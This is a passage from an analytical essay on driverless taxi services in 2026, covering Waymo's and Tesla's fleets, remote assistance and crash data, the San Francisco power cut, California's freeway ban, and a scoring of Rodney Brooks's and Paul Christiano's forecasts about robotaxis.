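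Such counts include cities where Waymo admits only invited riders, and they don't show how much of each city the service covers. Official boundaries can also be misleading. In August 2026, California allowed Waymo to operate in 18 counties, and Waymo's next report to the state listed more than three times as many neighborhoods as the one before. Hubbard calls the larger area "a statement of intent", because Waymo planned to expand into it gradually.

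Waymo's fleet has grown from about 300 cars in 2020 to more than 4,000. Safety recalls give the best count because they must cover every affected car. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June 2026 and 4,488 in November, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch.

Driverless taxis still provide a small share of all rides. Donnelly reports in *Waymo surpasses 1 million monthly rides in California* that Uber and Lyft together complete roughly 25 to 27 million trips a month in the state. Waymo's 1.5 million rides in September were therefore 5 to 6 percent of the three companies' combined total.

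Waymo's national share is lower because it doesn't operate in most of the country. California has just under 12 percent of the US population. If people elsewhere use Uber and Lyft as often as Californians do, the two companies give about 220 million rides a month nationally. Waymo gives two to three million, or about 1 percent. This estimate is rough, and the true share would be higher if Californians use ride-hailing more than other Americans.

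### Two targets for 2026 and 2027

In February 2026, when Waymo was giving about 400,000 paid rides a week in the United States, Mawakana said it would pass one million a week by the end of the year. It reached 500,000 in March, but by late November it looked very unlikely to reach a million in time.

FutureSearch notes that Alphabet left the weekly figure out of its July and October results. It estimates that the number in November was between 550,000 and 700,000, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about 50 percent more miles than in the spring. It expects Alphabet to report about 650,000 in early 2027, with a one-in-ten chance of more than 880,000.

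The size of the fleet suggests a similar number. In February, 3,000 cars gave 400,000 rides a week, or about 133 per car. At that rate, the 4,488 cars in the November recall would give just under 600,000 rides a week, and Waymo would need about 7,500 cars to reach a million.

The second target is a Waymo fleet of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). The figures come from a Semafor report that cited people familiar with the plans, so they are weaker evidence of a company promise than Mawakana's statement. In 2018, Waymo had already said it would buy up to 20,000 Jaguars.

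Between the June and November recalls, Waymo's fleet grew by about 120 cars a month. To reach 8,000 by the end of 2026, Waymo would have had to add about 3,500 in the last six weeks of the year. To reach 20,000 by the end of 2027, it would have to add about 1,200 a month, ten times the recent pace. This is possible if production increases as planned. Waymo is working toward a capacity of tens of thousands of vehicles a year at its factory near Phoenix, and Hyundai has said it will build tens of thousands of robotaxis for the company. But Waymo would also need depots, chargers, cleaners and enough passengers to keep the cars busy.

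Expansion on this scale is expensive. Hong reports that Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which includes Waymo and several other businesses, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. The loss was $1.43 billion a year earlier. Waymo raised $16 billion in February, and Bloomberg reports that $13 billion of it came from Alphabet. In the fall, Waymo took out its first large loan, for $5 billion.

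### Tesla

Tesla began offering rides in Austin in 2025, but the cars were not yet robotaxis because employees rode along as safety drivers.

Tesla didn't remove the monitors from all its cars at once. In March 2026, Levin wrote that Tesla still operated only in Austin and that a limited number of its cars ran without a monitor. On August 20, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the fleet there appeared to be fully autonomous. Most or all of the Austin cars had therefore probably lost their monitors by late August.

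By early September, Tesla said its taxis had driven one million miles unsupervised, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. Waymo's cars were covering that distance in less than two days. State records showed 420 autonomous Tesla vehicles registered in Texas, about a tenth the size of Waymo's national fleet.

The service then quickly expanded to more cities. By November it covered Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, San Antonio, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to Kothari in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. Tesla concentrated on Texas and Florida because their rules are looser. It also carries passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area, but California's rules require it to have drivers supervising the cars. Waymo has met the state's conditions for driverless service on many of the same streets.

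Most of Tesla's taxis are ordinary Model Y cars. The Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, joined the fleet in Austin in September and in Dallas in November. At the start of September, Tesla had registered 45 of them in Texas. Musk has said the company eventually plans to have two million in the United States, but Kothari is skeptical of that figure because of Tesla's record. Tesla has also invited some customers to buy a Cybercab for private use, with a subscription of $299 a month for the self-driving software. Kothari says it is unclear how a car without pedals would meet federal safety standards.

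Tesla's service is evidence that a company can run driverless taxis without lidar, at least on a small scale and in favorable places. Tesla has opened one city at a time and kept its cars within fixed boundaries, much as Waymo does. In 2019, Musk had instead expected new software to turn customers' cars into taxis across the country.

### Zoox and the Chinese services

Zoox designed its vehicle from the start as a taxi, with no driver's seat. In August 2024 it was still carrying only employees, in Las Vegas and Foster City, California. By March 2026 it was running pilot services in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, and that month it announced larger service areas in both cities and new tests in Austin and Miami, according to Levin. Federal permission allows Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles, but that number is not the size of its fleet.

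China has several driverless taxi companies, including Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide. Baidu's service, Apollo Go, is the closest to Waymo in size. Baidu reported in the fall of 2025 that it was giving more than 250,000 driverless rides a week, a level Waymo had reached that April. It has since expanded abroad, launching a service with Uber in Dubai in February 2026, as ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported. WeRide has also tested in the United States, where it drove more than 40,000 miles in California in 2023 and got the state's permission in August 2024 to carry passengers in its test cars, according to Mathews.

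## Remote help and crash rates in today's services

Brooks argues that robotaxis only look driverless, because remote staff help them so often. He wrote in January 2026 that the companies don't publish the rate but "it is believed to be every few miles of driving", and gave no source. California has since collected data that allow a partial check, and its records also show how often the cars drive empty and how often they hit something.

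### How often the cars need help

Brooks believes he saw one such call outside his house in San Francisco. In November 2025 a FedEx driver on his steep, narrow street was unloading a nine-foot delivery for him, which stuck out past the side of the truck. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks had to walk straight at it three times to make it back away. The car then stood still for a while, turned partway around, paused again and drove back up the hill. He inferred that a remote employee had finally told it where to go, and thought any human driver would have turned around much sooner.

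The state's figures suggest that long stops of this kind are uncommon. From July to September 2026, Waymo's cars in California made 161,824 stops in which remote staff helped them, according to Hubbard. In that period they drove 33.3 million miles and gave 4.08 million rides, so they made about one such stop every 200 miles, or four per 100 rides. If "every few miles" means every three miles, Brooks's rate is nearly 70 times higher.

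But the two figures don't measure the same thing. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) defines a "stoppage event" in its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). The car must have stopped, be unable to proceed without outside help, and stay there for at least 30 seconds in fleet-wide figures or two minutes in reports on individual incidents. Waiting at a red light, yielding, and letting passengers in or out don't count.

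Hubbard's total probably uses one of these two thresholds. If so, it leaves out every question an employee answers while the car is still moving and every stop that ends within half a minute. Both may be common. Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026), which includes the company's passenger safety plan, says that staff normally respond within seconds and that the car can continue on its own after most requests.

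San Francisco had suggested that reporting every call for remote assistance could be useful. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox wanted to report only the stopped cars that someone had to go and fetch. The commission chose a definition between the two, so the public still has no count of all requests. The count of stops may also slightly overstate how often cars need help. Waymo (2026) points out that, without reviewing each stop, nobody can be certain that the car needed the help it received.

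Staff numbers offer another way to test Brooks's figure. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time, while its cars drove over four million miles a week. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes about 11,760 hours of work a week, or one hour for about every 340 miles driven. The table shows how busy the agents would be at different rates.

| If each car asks for help every | Requests per agent per hour | Time available for each request |
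|---|---|---|
| 3 miles | 113 | 32 seconds |
| 10 miles | 34 | 1 minute 46 seconds |
| 50 miles | 7 | 9 minutes |
| 200 miles | 1.7 | 35 minutes |

Brooks's rate is therefore possible, since some questions take only seconds to answer. But it would keep all 70 agents busy almost constantly, including those who mainly deal with crashes and the police. At one request every 200 miles, most agents would have little to do. The true rate is probably between the two.

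### Whether remote help rules out Level 4

Brooks is wrong to say that remote help rules out Level 4, since SAE's examples of remote help involve Level 4 cars. The standard requires a Level 4 car to stop safely if something goes wrong, but not to complete every trip without advice.

California's regulations similarly define an autonomous vehicle as one that can drive "without the active physical control or monitoring of a natural person", and tie this definition to SAE Levels 3 to 5 (*Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 228.02*). A remote agent who tells a car which lane is closed off by cones is not controlling it, and Waymo says its agents don't watch the cars continuously either.

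Brooks's objection makes more sense as a complaint about usefulness. A car can meet the standard by stopping safely and still be a poor taxi. It can also get in other road users' way. The commission notes that a car's fallback stop is ideally out of traffic but sometimes in an active lane.

Waymo's safety plan says that agents on its Event Response Team can, in rare cases, move a stopped car themselves at very low speed over a very short distance, for instance from a freeway lane onto the shoulder. If the agent steers and brakes in real time, this is remote driving. Waymo told Congress in February 2026 that its staff had never moved a robotaxi this way on US roads, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

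### What remote help and empty miles cost

Brooks predicts that the rate of human intervention will decide whether robotaxis make a profit. Waymo's February figures of 400,000 rides and 11,760 hours of agents' time a week work out to roughly 34 rides per agent hour. If an agent costs $30 an hour, a figure chosen only for illustration, remote assistance adds about 90 cents to the cost of a ride. A taxi driver who earned the same and completed two or three rides an hour would cost $10 to $15 a ride.

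The actual cost may be even lower. Axios reported that about half of the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, and that no other company in the Senate inquiry used overseas staff. At this cost, remote assistance offsets only a small part of what Waymo saves on drivers, so the agents' wages alone don't show that robotaxis are too expensive to run.

The services also pay people to clean the cars and plug them in at the depots, and tow-truck operators to collect the ones that break down. Brooks describes an app called Honk, through which Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. A human taxi driver does most of this as part of the job. Outsiders can't easily add up these costs because they depend on how often each job comes up.

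Empty driving may matter more. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars in California drove 47.9 percent of their miles without a passenger in the third quarter of 2026, up from 41.1 percent in the second. The average ride was 4.25 miles, but the fleet drove about 8.2 miles per ride, up from about 6.7 in the previous quarter.

Fares have to cover the cost of all those miles, including electricity, wear on the car and remote help. The cars needed help at the same rate in both quarters, about 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, but they drove more miles per ride, so stops rose from about 3.3 to 4 per 100 rides. Ordinary ride-hailing drivers also cover many miles without a passenger, but they usually pay for the fuel and the car themselves, while Waymo pays the whole cost.

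The share of empty miles had been falling before this. It went from 51.5 percent in January 2024 to 44.3 percent in September 2025, according to The Overhead Wire's *What CPUC Data Reveals About Waymo’s Deadheading and Utilization*, and much of what remained came from cars waiting for their next trip. Hubbard suggests three possible reasons for the recent rise:

- Waymo added cars faster than it gained passengers.
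- It sent cars into new areas to prepare for service there.
- It spread its cars less efficiently while they were only partly back on the freeways.

All three could be temporary, but the first would last if demand kept growing more slowly than the fleet.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, according to AI Incident Database's *Remote assistance and fleet management system*. Many traffic lights went dark. Drivers in the city are supposed to treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, and Waymo had designed its cars to do the same. But the cars sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for an answer.

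Waymo described the day in a filing to the commission:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first signals failed, and the cars had no notable trouble with them |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo began calling some cars back because its own buildings had lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rose far above normal, and agents took longer to answer |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspended rides and hurried to park its cars or bring them back |
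| Next day | Service resumed, except where the power was still out |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96 percent of these cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo's staff or others had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, of which there were at most 63. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic.

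Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no long stop. But the cars that stopped were enough to block the streets. Brooks describes "lots and lots" of normally busy intersections filled with stationary Waymos.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 20 agents can each answer one request a minute, and 300 cars each send a request every half hour. The agents easily handle the ten requests that arrive each minute. Then the traffic lights fail, and each moving car sends a request every ten minutes instead. Now 30 requests arrive each minute and the agents can answer only 20, so the queue grows until about 100 cars are waiting at junctions. It stops there because waiting cars don't send new requests, and the 200 cars still moving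 send about 20 a minute. In a real city, the waiting cars would also hold up the others.

The cars' average performance would have given little warning of this. One request every ten or 50 miles is easy to handle when requests are spread across different times and places. In a power cut, many cars need help at once, and they all respond in the same way because they run the same software. Human drivers also make mistakes at dark signals, but each decides alone, without waiting for an office to reply. In 2017, Brooks had imagined "hordes" of identical cars stuck at a closed street, and the power cut caused something similar across a large part of a city.

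Outside experts blamed the company's planning more than its driving software. Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics center at George Mason University and once advised the federal road-safety regulator, told Carrier Management (2025) that the federal government should regulate remote operations and require companies to keep a backup for catastrophic failures.

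Waymo said it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was small. Brooks calls them a debugging feature that Waymo should have outgrown before putting so many cars on the road. The two accounts largely agree that checks that caused almost no trouble with a few dozen cars became a bottleneck with hundreds.

Waymo has since added an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase. Staff can also now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. By March 2026 Waymo had also concluded that during a blackout a car should proceed as if at a four-way stop even if nobody has answered its request, according to Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026).

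This reduces the need for remote staff by letting the car take a little more risk. A wrong decision at a dark junction can cause a crash, while waiting usually causes only a delay. The 7,000 successful crossings suggest that the risk is small. But the fix is specific to power cuts. Brooks asks what would happen in a major earthquake, when the phone network might fail and the support workers would have to look after themselves.

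### Crash rates

Waymo regularly publishes comparisons of its cars with human drivers. In its January 2026 filing, it reported that its driverless cars have fewer crashes that injure someone, fewer that cause serious injuries and fewer that set off an airbag. New company figures in October 2026 indicated that this advantage had not shrunk as the fleet grew, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). *What experts say about LA’s autonomous cars and their safety record* (Perez, 2026) also describes the record as improving, with caveats.

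Waymo passed 200 million miles in August 2026, more than the 161 million that Kalra and Paddock's method requires to detect a 20 percent improvement in reported injuries. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for a large difference in injury rates between Waymo and human drivers, and the main uncertainty is whether the comparison is fair.

Waymo makes the comparison itself, largely from its own research, and chooses which human drivers to compare its cars with. That doesn't make the result wrong. The benchmark covers ordinary roads but not freeways. A good benchmark would also match the cities, neighborhoods and times of day in which Waymo's cars drive, because downtown streets on a Saturday night are more dangerous than a quiet suburb in the morning.

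The result also depends on which drivers the robotaxi replaces. Ordinary drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. They are the right comparison for estimating the effect of replacing average traffic with robotaxis. But a passenger who chooses a Waymo over a sober professional driver in a new car would probably gain less safety than that comparison suggests.

California's figures suggest that Waymo is improving. Hubbard notes that the company reported 201 collisions in the state from July to September 2026, down from 291 in the previous three months, although its cars drove 18 percent more miles. The rate fell from about 10.3 to 6.0 collisions per million miles. If collisions happen independently, the 95 percent confidence intervals are roughly 9.1 to 11.5 and 5.2 to 6.9, which don't overlap, so the fall is too large to be due to chance.

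Better software is only one possible reason that collisions per mile fell. The mix of roads changed during those months, and empty cars drove a larger share of the miles. Hubbard points out that collisions also fell by about 29 percent per ride, so the extra empty miles can't explain the whole improvement.

These figures can't show whether Waymo is safer than human drivers. Using older national data, Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at about 1.9 reported crashes per million miles, which would make Waymo look three times worse. But the state counts any contact with a Waymo car, however minor, while human drivers often don't report a scraped bumper. Injuries and airbag deployments are better for comparison because fewer go unrecorded.

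### Why the mileage is too low for a claim about deaths

Waymo adds about 50 million driverless miles every three months, according to El Español, so its total was probably between 250 and 300 million by early December 2026. That is close to the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed, so even a record with no deaths would barely count as evidence.

A single death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million. The human rate includes every crash death, whoever caused the crash, so a fair test would also have to count deaths in crashes where another driver was at fault for hitting a Waymo. Even robotaxis five times safer than human drivers would have only about a 55 percent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death.

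The human death rate in the calculation also comes from all American roads, including fast rural highways. Robotaxis drive mostly in cities, where speeds are lower and a typical mile is probably less deadly. Waymo would need more miles to show the same thing if it were compared with a lower human rate.

Waymo's cars therefore haven't yet driven enough miles to show that they kill fewer people. A lower rate of serious injuries makes this plausible, because many fatal crashes resemble those that cause serious injuries. But a rare fault could kill people without changing the injury rate much, especially on freeways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out.

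### School buses and emergency vehicles

Crash rates also miss dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. In Austin, a Waymo drove past a school bus in an incident that involved the company's remote agents, according to TechYes' *Robotaxi remote assistance markey investigation waymo tesla*. The incident suggests that the people who correct a car's mistakes can also contribute to them.

Fire and police departments have complained for years about driverless cars blocking streets. In the months before August 2023, when Waymo won approval to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, city officials documented dozens of cases in which driverless cars stopped unexpectedly and got in the way of traffic, Mexico Business News reported.

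In January 2026 a Waymo representative told the commission that cars stalled during the power cut had also obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", but would not say how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, the company released the count of 1,593 stops and said it knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved a car themselves. The number of emergency vehicles delayed by its cars could be higher.

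Waymo has tried to make its cars easier for emergency workers to deal with. A code on the window connects them to a hotline, where an agent can let a police officer switch the car to manual mode and drive it away. By January 2026 the company had trained more than 11,500 emergency workers in California. Brooks objects that this makes police officers and firefighters compensate for the cars' weaknesses, and that they would have the least time to do so in a disaster.

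Zoox has had similar problems. Some of its cars got stuck in an area of Las Vegas that police had blocked off, and it took about ten minutes to get them out even with remote assistance, Axios reported.

Better data may come from two California agencies, the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) and the DMV. The CPUC requires companies to report whether a car blocked a fire station or an emergency vehicle each time it stopped for two minutes or more during passenger service. Waymo has claimed confidentiality for parts of its reports, and the CPUC redacts those parts while it reviews the claims, according to its *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*. The DMV has had its own rules for reporting stuck cars and system failures since April 28, 2026 (California DMV, 2026).

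### The freeway bans

Waymo took its cars off freeways twice in 2026. The first pause lasted more than two months, from the spring until the end of July. The second began on November 17, when the DMV barred the cars from California's freeways and called them an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo linked the order to "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101 (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*).

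Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. Its cars had been allowed on them in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A national pause makes sense if the fault is in software that all the cars share.

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) discusses the ban alongside the company's safety claims. The two don't contradict each other, because Waymo's comparison covers surface streets, while the DMV was acting on a particular danger on freeways. A regulator can also act on repeated failures of the same kind without waiting for a bad crash rate.

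Roadworks are harder for a robotaxi on a freeway than in a city. Crews move lanes and barriers from one night to the next, so a detailed map can be out of date within hours. A car that can't interpret the new layout on a city street can slow down or stop and wait for remote advice with little danger. Remote agents have much less time to help on a freeway, where a car that stops in a lane may be hit from behind, and one that drives into a closed lane may come upon workers on foot while travelling at high speed.

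New problems are also likely to keep appearing as the service grows. In August 2026, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* reported that Waymo's cars kept meeting unexpected situations that they had "no script to handle". A larger fleet encounters more rare events each week even if each car drives as well as before, and every new city or type of road brings some that are new to the software. The cars can therefore improve on familiar streets while failing in new ways elsewhere.

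The DMV's response was much narrower than in 2023, when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits altogether. Waymo could still carry passengers on ordinary streets, where it has most of its experience and its best evidence of safety.

### What Tesla's data can show

Tesla has published far less evidence about its taxis. According to Brooks, its first fleet in Austin had about 30 cars, and the company had reported at least seven accidents by October 2025, even though an employee sat in the front of each car. These figures don't give a crash rate because they don't include the number of miles driven. The employees may also have prevented other accidents.

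By early September 2026, Tesla's taxis had driven one million miles with nobody supervising them. This shows that the cars can complete many ordinary trips without a safety driver, but it is too little driving to show that they are as safe as people. By Kalra and Paddock's method, they would have to drive at least 1.6 million miles without a crash to show that they crash no more often than people do, and at least 3.9 million without an injury to show the same for injuries. One million miles without a death would rule out only death rates above about 275 times the human rate.

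Tesla's customers have driven many more miles with its Level 2 software, but their crash record measures the software and the driver together, so it can't show how many crashes the car would have had alone.

California's records also can't be used to compare Tesla with Waymo. According to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), Waymo, Zoox, Nuro, Tensor and WeRide reported to its programs for autonomous passenger services between April and June 2026, but Tesla did not. Tesla's taxis in the state still have human drivers. The commission therefore has no count of driverless stops, collisions or empty miles for Tesla.

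## Scoring the forecasts

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to review it every New Year's Day until 2050, when he would be 95. He complained that academics and entrepreneurs made wild forecasts about AI and took no responsibility for them. His list lets readers test a leading skeptic's dates as strictly as the executives', nearly all of which had failed.

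The table shows how four of Brooks's predictions about driverless taxis, and his 2019 forecast about Tesla, had turned out by December 2026. Each has two verdicts because Brooks usually argues that a car isn't driverless if it can call a person for help.

| Forecast | Date | If remote assistance is allowed | If it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi service in one major US city, with marked stops and limits on weather and hours | Not before 2022 (later given as 2021) | Wrong if the suburbs of Phoenix count, otherwise right | Right |
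| Similar services over wider areas in ten major cities | Not before 2025 | Right | Right |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | Not before 2028 | Almost certainly right | Almost certainly right |
| Free choice of pick-up and drop-off points in part of one major city | Not before 2032 | Wrong by about eight years | Right so far |
| Number of Tesla robotaxis in service | Zero on December 31, 2020 | Right | Right |

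### The four taxi predictions

Brooks's recent scorecards give 2021 as the date for the first taxi service. His original table and *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021) both gave 2022. The date changed to 2021 in his review a year later, although he wrote in January 2026 that he had never changed the text of that column. The change was probably a copying error, and it doesn't affect the verdict.

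Waymo opened its driverless service near Phoenix to the public on October 8, 2020, almost three months before 2021 and 15 months before 2022. It also did more than Brooks had described, because he expected passengers to board at marked stops like bus stops.

Brooks's best defense is that he specified a major city. Waymo's service was in Chandler and nearby suburbs, and he called such places "the most benign public suburbs imaginable". Chandler had about 276,000 residents in the 2020 census, making it one of the country's hundred biggest cities, but most people don't picture its wide, quiet streets when they read "major US city". In San Francisco, Cruise carried its first driverless passenger, one of its own employees, in late 2021 and didn't charge for rides until June 2022. If only a city like San Francisco counts, Brooks was right by a few months.

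Brooks's date for ten cities was the most accurate. Waymo reached its tenth metropolitan area on February 24, 2026, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Opens Up Service in Orlando, Dallas, Houston, & San Antonio* (2026). At first, only a small number of invited riders could use the four newest services, as Engadget's *Waymo will start offering robotaxi rides in four more cities* noted. Brooks also expected the same cars to work with human drivers at other times, which has not happened. The closest match is in Austin and Atlanta, where Uber customers may get either a Waymo or a human driver.

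Waymo would have to reach 50 cities by the end of 2027 to prove the third prediction wrong. It went from five to 15 in the first ten months of 2026, or one new city a month, and would need to add two and a half a month from then on. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, declared this prediction correct 18 months early for much the same reason.

Brooks's 2032 prediction was badly wrong. He concedes that San Francisco has had a service that "looks and feels like this" since 2024, but says it isn't driverless because people still help the cars remotely. He also complains that Waymo's app chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his door. This second objection is valid even if remotely assisted cars count as driverless, because he had specified "arbitrary" locations. But a passenger can travel between almost any two addresses in the service area with at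 most a short walk at each end. That is much closer to the Uber-like service he predicted for 2032 than to the service with marked stops that he expected first.

The Tesla forecast is the easiest of the five to score. In May 2019 Brooks defined what would count as a robotaxi, and at the end of 2020 no car met that definition, though a single one would have proved him wrong.

### Whether assisted cars should count

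Brooks's record depends heavily on whether one counts cars that use remote assistance. His 2018 post had no rule about such cars. A year later he said a driverless taxi must have no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely", which rules out remote driving but not remote advice. His three conditions for a Tesla robotaxi didn't mention remote staff, and in 2017 he had told Templeton that such staff would be part of the solution.

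He has also applied the stricter definition unevenly. In January 2021 he refused to count Waymo's Phoenix service because it had "remote overseers". But after taking three rides with Cruise in 2022, he called it "a truly driverless taxi service" in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023). A year later, after Cruise admitted that its staff intervened a few percent of the time, he wrote that it had not been driverless. In July 2026 he decided to accept assisted cars for the 50-city prediction, because "the world has changed out from under me". This did not change the result, since the prediction held under either definition. If he made the same concession for the 2032 prediction, he would have to mark it wrong.

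His objection in 2021 was reasonable given what he knew. Waymo would not tell reporters whether one overseer looked after more than one car, and a company that needs a full-time overseer for every car has moved the driver's job to an office without eliminating it. By February 2026, however, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

The looser definition is therefore fairer for scoring his list. It fits what he wrote when he made the predictions. It also allows them to be proved wrong, which might never happen under the stricter definition because a company has little reason to give up its remote staff, even if its cars hardly ever need them.

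The 2018 post did contain another condition that protects Brooks. He wrote that his milestones were about "viable sustainable businesses", whose owners were "actually making money". No American robotaxi company has shown that it makes a profit, so on this reading none of the milestones has been reached. In his 2023 scorecard he wrote that Cruise was losing $5 million a day with about 32 cars and was "decades away from profitability". The condition is fair for judging an industry, but it turns a prediction about when passengers could ride in driverless taxis into one about company profits, and most people who read only the table would have missed it.

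### How to score a one-sided forecast

A no-earlier-than forecast can fail in only one direction. If the event comes decades late, or never, the forecast still counts as right.

Brooks noticed this problem himself. He had predicted that no freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021, and that no profitable garage where cars park themselves would open before 2023. Neither appeared, but in January 2022 he admitted this was because nobody was working on them, and asked, "do I really deserve credit?" He recolored the lane prediction to mark it as too optimistic.

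Comparing his success rate with the executives' is misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose two people agree that an event is equally likely to happen in any year from 2021 to 2040. One predicts it will happen no earlier than 2023, and the other predicts it will happen by the end of 2038. Each has a 90 percent chance of being right, and they hold the same view even though their dates are about 15 years apart. If the second person had instead promised the event by the end of 2022, as an executive might, the chance of being right would have been only 10 percent.

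A no-earlier-than forecast is riskier the later its date. In 2018, almost anyone could have safely predicted that 50 cities would not have driverless taxis before 2020. Brooks's prediction that no major city would have an Uber-like service before 2032 was much bolder, and it failed the most clearly of his four taxi predictions.

Brooks also gave no probabilities with his predictions, so nobody can tell how confident he was. The Brier score can still show how he would have done at a given level of confidence. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the forecast comes true and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. If Brooks had been 90 percent sure of each of the four taxi predictions, each success would score 0.01 and each failure 0.81. The averages below treat the 50-city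 prediction as right.

| What counts as a driverless taxi service | Predictions right | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Only cars with no remote assistance | 4 of 4 | 0.01 |
| Assisted cars, but not in the Phoenix suburbs | 3 of 4 | 0.21 |
| Assisted cars, including in the Phoenix suburbs | 2 of 4 | 0.41 |

The same list can therefore look nearly perfect or worse than guessing, depending on the definition. Four predictions are also too few to judge a forecaster by, especially when all four depend on the same industry.

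Another approach is to treat each of Brooks's dates as his best guess. He sometimes does this himself, as when he called the first taxi prediction both correct and "wildly optimistic". By this measure, his dates were within two years for the first service and for ten cities, and eight years too late for free choice of destination. He wrote in January 2026 that his predictions as a whole had been slightly too optimistic, but for driverless taxis that is true only on the strict definition.

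A few of his predictions can fail by coming true too early as well as too late. He said that between 2027 and 2031 a major city would ban parking and human drivers from a sizable area so that driverless cars could move freely there. In July 2026 he wrote that no city, except perhaps Singapore, had even considered this and that his 2031 date was "in grave danger".

A bet also commits both sides to a position. In *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, the programmer Jeff Atwood announced a $10,000 bet with fellow programmer John Carmack. Carmack wins if Level 5 cars are commercially available to passengers in major cities by January 1, 2030, and the loser donates the money to a charity of the winner's choice. Because the stakes are equal, the bet implies that Carmack thought the chance of this was at least 50% and Atwood thought it was lower.

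Prediction markets give a numerical probability. In June 2025, Tesla's taxi service in Austin was open only to invited riders, many of them well-known Tesla fans. Fortune (2025) reported that bettors put the chance of Tesla opening it to all residents in July at less than one in three. The service didn't open to everyone that month, and in December Tesla was still vetting its passengers, according to Brooks. A forecast of 30 percent would have received a Brier score of 0.09.

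### Paul Christiano's bets

In early 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. Almost everyone he spoke to disagreed, so he made about a dozen similar bets.

That April he put the probability at 60 percent, so he expected to gain $20 on average from a $100 bet at even odds (0.6 × $100 − 0.4 × $100). He was mainly testing the general idea that seven years is a long time and that people are too confident that today's obstacles will last. He lowered his estimate to between 50 and 60 percent in mid-2017 and to below 50 percent by 2018.

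He lost, because in July 2023 only Waymo's service in Phoenix clearly met the terms. Cruise and Waymo were also carrying passengers in San Francisco, but people had to join a waiting list, and many of Cruise's customers could ride only at night and in half of the city. Ten cities had services open to everyone about three years later, roughly ten and a half years after his first bets rather than seven.

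Christiano concluded that he should have said 30 to 40 percent. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours studying the subject, and thought he had given too little weight to obstacles that experts knew about but found hard to explain. He denied that the outcome had been obvious, and said 10 percent would have been about as unreasonable as 60. The result alone can't show whether he was right about that. A forecast of 10 percent would have earned a better Brier score than his 60 percent (0.01 against 0.36), but so would a forecast of zero, which nobody could have justified in 2016. The dozen bets can't show it either, because they all depended on the same event.

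Most of the people he consulted in technology and universities thought 50 percent was too high, including three who worked on self-driving cars and thought it was crazy. At about the same time, executives were promising fleets by 2020 or 2021. This suggests that the promises misrepresented what many engineers believed and misled anyone who took the headlines for expert opinion.

The evidence is limited because three engineers are a tiny sample and Christiano was describing their views seven years later. Ten cities is also a demanding target, so an engineer could have expected a good service in one city by 2020 and still bet against ten by 2023. But the people who took the bets risked their own money and gained nothing by sounding pessimistic.

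### His 2023 forecast

After losing, Christiano made a new forecast. His median was about two and a half years until the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities, meaning he thought this equally likely to happen before or after around the end of January 2026.

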